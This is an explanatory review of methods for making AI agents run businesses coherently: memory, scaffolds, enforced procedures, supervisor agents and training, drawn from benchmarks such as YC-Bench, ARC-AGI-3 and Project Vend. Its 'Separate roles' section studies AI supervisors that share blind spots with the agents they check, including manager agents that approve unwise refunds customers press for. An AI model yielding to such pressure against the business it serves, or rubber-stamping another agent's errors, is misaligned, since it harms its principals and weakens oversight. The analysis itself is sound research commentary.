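A lesson can also be right for one job and harmful for another. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, had agents repair several families of software faults. Showing agents only the lessons from the family they were repairing raised average performance from 0.713 to 0.816, with everything else fixed. In another test, agents that used one memory for all families did slightly worse than agents that never updated their memory. Cheng and colleagues also checked each lesson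 by running code before storing it, but a café has no equally quick way to test a lesson about what its regulars prefer.

### Whether agents use what they store

He and colleagues say that to stay coherent, an agent has to notice something, record it, retrieve it and act on it. YC-Bench's scaffold handled retrieval by showing agents their notes at every turn, but they still broke their own rules. In E-Commerce Bench, agents had to choose to read their notes. Claude Opus 4.8 spent 4.7% of its calls on notes, the largest share of any agent, but still tended to pay more on repeat orders than if its past prices had come in random order. Qwen3.5-Plus never wrote a note and did worst on this measure, so notes may have helped a little.

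*Remember When It Matters* (2026) addresses this with a second agent that manages memory. It records facts, tool results and unfinished goals, and before each action by the main agent it decides whether a reminder would help. On simulated customer-service tasks, these selective reminders worked better on average than showing the main agent the whole memory every time. When the researchers removed the memory but kept the reminders, results on the airline tasks fell below those of an agent with no help. The reminders worked best when they brought back something the main agent had seen but was no longer using, which is what went wrong in the "forgotten note" version of the café's loss.

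Recent models get some benefit from their own notes. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra did worse in a game when the researchers disabled the procedures the agents had written.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests whether agents improve across linked professional assignments. Each of its 120 tasks has five levels, and an agent must pass each level to reach the next. In one task, an engineer lists the bugs that affect an old chip design, uses the list to diagnose a fault, and eventually writes notices for customers. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.67% of the levels when it could revise failed work once after feedback. It finished all five levels in 28 tasks.

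Across 17 combinations of model and scaffold, the median success rate was 62.5% on the first level and 8.33% for completing all five. An agent with a constant 62.5% chance at each level would complete all five about 9.5% of the time (0.625^5). Anything the agents learned didn't outweigh the greater difficulty of the later levels. The researchers note that measuring memory's contribution would require a comparison in which the agent's memory is reset before each task, and they haven't reported one.

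### One model, two scaffolds

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's context management. With the standard scaffold, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The other scaffold keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one action to the next and compacts long conversations.

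The two best scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons, but the gap is large at every setting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | OpenAI's context management |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning helped a lot with the standard scaffold and hardly at all with the other. The model probably used much of the extra reasoning to work out again what it had already understood. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes this problem in GPT-5.6 Sol. When the model kept its reasoning and used compaction, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it needed only a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI was testing its own model and reports only the combined effect of the two changes, but ARC Prize's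 results for Astra are consistent with its findings.

These scores are good evidence that a scaffold can make a capable model look less capable than it is, but only indirect evidence about business. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, so a rule the agent discovers stays true, whereas a supplier can change its prices. The games also contain everything needed to solve them, and people without special experience can do so. A lack of local knowledge or professional judgment therefore can't hold an agent back in the games the way it can in a shop.

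A context setting that helps one model may hurt another. In the YC-Bench test of longer histories, going from 20 turns to 30 raised GPT-5.4 Mini's final funds by 123% but reduced the number of jobs GPT-5.4 completed in a given time by over 60%.

### Procedures and calculations

An agent that is told to check its costs can still fail to do it. An enforced procedure makes the check automatic. When the agent proposes a price, code looks up what the item cost and allows the sale only if the price is higher.

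A similar check could have enforced the formula that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote down and ignored in YC-Bench:

work required / staff output per hour < hours until the deadline

Of the 17 failed jobs that He and colleagues classified, 41% would have succeeded if the agent had assigned all eight employees. Code that applied the formula to every new job and accounted for work already under way would probably have prevented many of these failures.

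The formula wouldn't have caught clients who understate the work. Suppose a job needs 1,000 units of work, the staff complete 40 units an hour, and 60 working hours remain. The formula gives 25 hours, so the agent accepts. The client then raises the job to 3,000 units, which takes 75 hours, more than the 60 available. A programmer could add a check on each client's history, but would first have to realize that clients do this, since a procedure can replace judgment only in the cases its author anticipated.

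The same limit appeared in Project Vend, where requiring price research made quotes more realistic but did nothing to stop the onion contract. Anthropic says guardrails need to be general enough to cover unexpected behavior without holding back the business. A ban on unusual requests would have blocked the onion contract but might also have blocked the branded stress balls, the shop's most popular custom product.

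There is little controlled evidence on procedures. *Continual Learning Exam* compares the same six models in two scaffolds, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. All six passed more levels in Hermes-Agent, by an average of 9.56 points with one attempt and 11.42 when they could revise after feedback. But the scaffolds differ in many ways, so the comparison shows that the choice of scaffold matters but not which features help.

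### Separate roles and shared blind spots

Splitting work between agents makes the most sense when each needs different information or tools. An agent that handles only T-shirts doesn't have to read about late milk deliveries, so its context stays shorter. Project Vend's merchandise agent and the memory agent in *Remember When It Matters* both had narrow jobs like this.

A supervisor is useful only if it catches mistakes the other agent misses. Say a shopkeeper agent requests 100 unwise refunds, and its manager would normally refuse 80% of such requests. If the two agents' mistakes are unrelated, 20 refunds get through. But if both agents give in to the same 60 customers, the manager approves those 60 requests and 20% of the other 40, for a total of 68. Adding a third copy of the model would stop few of those 60 refunds.

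Project Vend's manager may have been so lenient because it ran on the same model as the shopkeeper, or because the two had long conversations. To find out which, Anthropic could give the same refund requests to a fresh copy of that model that hasn't talked to the shopkeeper, and to a different model. If the fresh copy refused most of them, the conversations would be the more likely cause.

Checking is easier when someone has already decided what to look for. *Continual Learning Exam* uses DeepSeek V4 Flash to grade each assignment on about 27 specific items that professionals wrote for it. In a sample, the model agreed with human judgments on 96.86% of items. A manager deciding whether to forgive an employee for being late has no such list to check the decision against.

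### Training on long tasks and company records

In reinforcement learning on a business simulator, the agent would play the same year many times, and training would make the decisions from its more profitable runs more likely. It is hard to tell which decisions made a run profitable. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 3,668 tool calls per run in E-Commerce Bench, and the final balance alone can't show which of them helped. Training could discourage a sensible price set in March because of a terrible order placed in May. Rewarding smaller steps gives clearer feedback, but it teaches the agent the designer's beliefs about how to run a shop well.

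*ActiveMem* (2026) trained a memory system on questions with two objectives, and the system continued to beat the alternatives on longer tasks with more objectives. This small result suggests that a model can learn a general skill of managing memory, but answering questions is very different from managing stock.

The evidence that training helps models run businesses is less direct. Scores on Vending-Bench 2 have risen, but outsiders can't tell whether developers trained their models on similar simulations. A proper test would train a model to run a vending machine, then compare it with the untrained version at running a coffee roastery and a contract startup, using the same scaffold. If the trained model improved only at running the vending machine, it would mostly have learned that market.

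A company could also fine-tune a model on its own emails, orders and customer conversations. The customer-support study suggests this could plausibly pass on skills that people can't explain. Facts that change, such as a supplier's prices, are better kept in a database, where they are much easier to update than in a model's parameters. Orders don't record the options a good manager considered and rejected, and a single café may have too few orders for a model to learn from.

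The experiments with lessons and transcripts can't show whether training would work better. *More Memory, Worse Agents*, *Continual Learning Bench* and *Continual Learning Exam* all kept the models' parameters fixed.

### Which remedy fits which gap

| Remedy | Coherence | Local knowledge | Tacit judgment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | Keep plans and conclusions available | Preserve only what the agent has already found | No direct help |
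| Records and notes | Help if the agent acts on them | Store facts about customers and suppliers | Supply examples, but the agent must draw the right lesson |
| Procedures and code | Apply a rule every time | Can make the agent consult a source | Replace some of it with an expert's explicit rules |
| Separate roles | Keep each agent's context shorter | Help if one role has access to new information | Little help if every agent has the same blind spot |
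| Training | Can make the model more consistent | Suits stable patterns better than changing facts | The most plausible route, given enough good examples |

The evidence that these methods help is strongest for coherence, where changing the scaffold alone has produced large gains. The sales-forecasting results also show that agents can learn some local patterns from experience. But researchers designed that task around patterns an agent could discover from the data, so success there doesn't show that an agent has a shopkeeper's tacit knowledge.

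None of these experiments isolates tacit judgment. The customer-support study comes closest, but its assistant also supplied ordinary information. A direct test could build on the ordering comparison suggested for Andon Market by comparing an agent with experienced café managers. Researchers would then train the agent on the managers' past decisions and repeat the comparison at cafés left out of the training data. If training closed most of the gap between the agent and the managers, and a written checklist of the managers' rules did not, the agent would probably have acquired some of their judgment.
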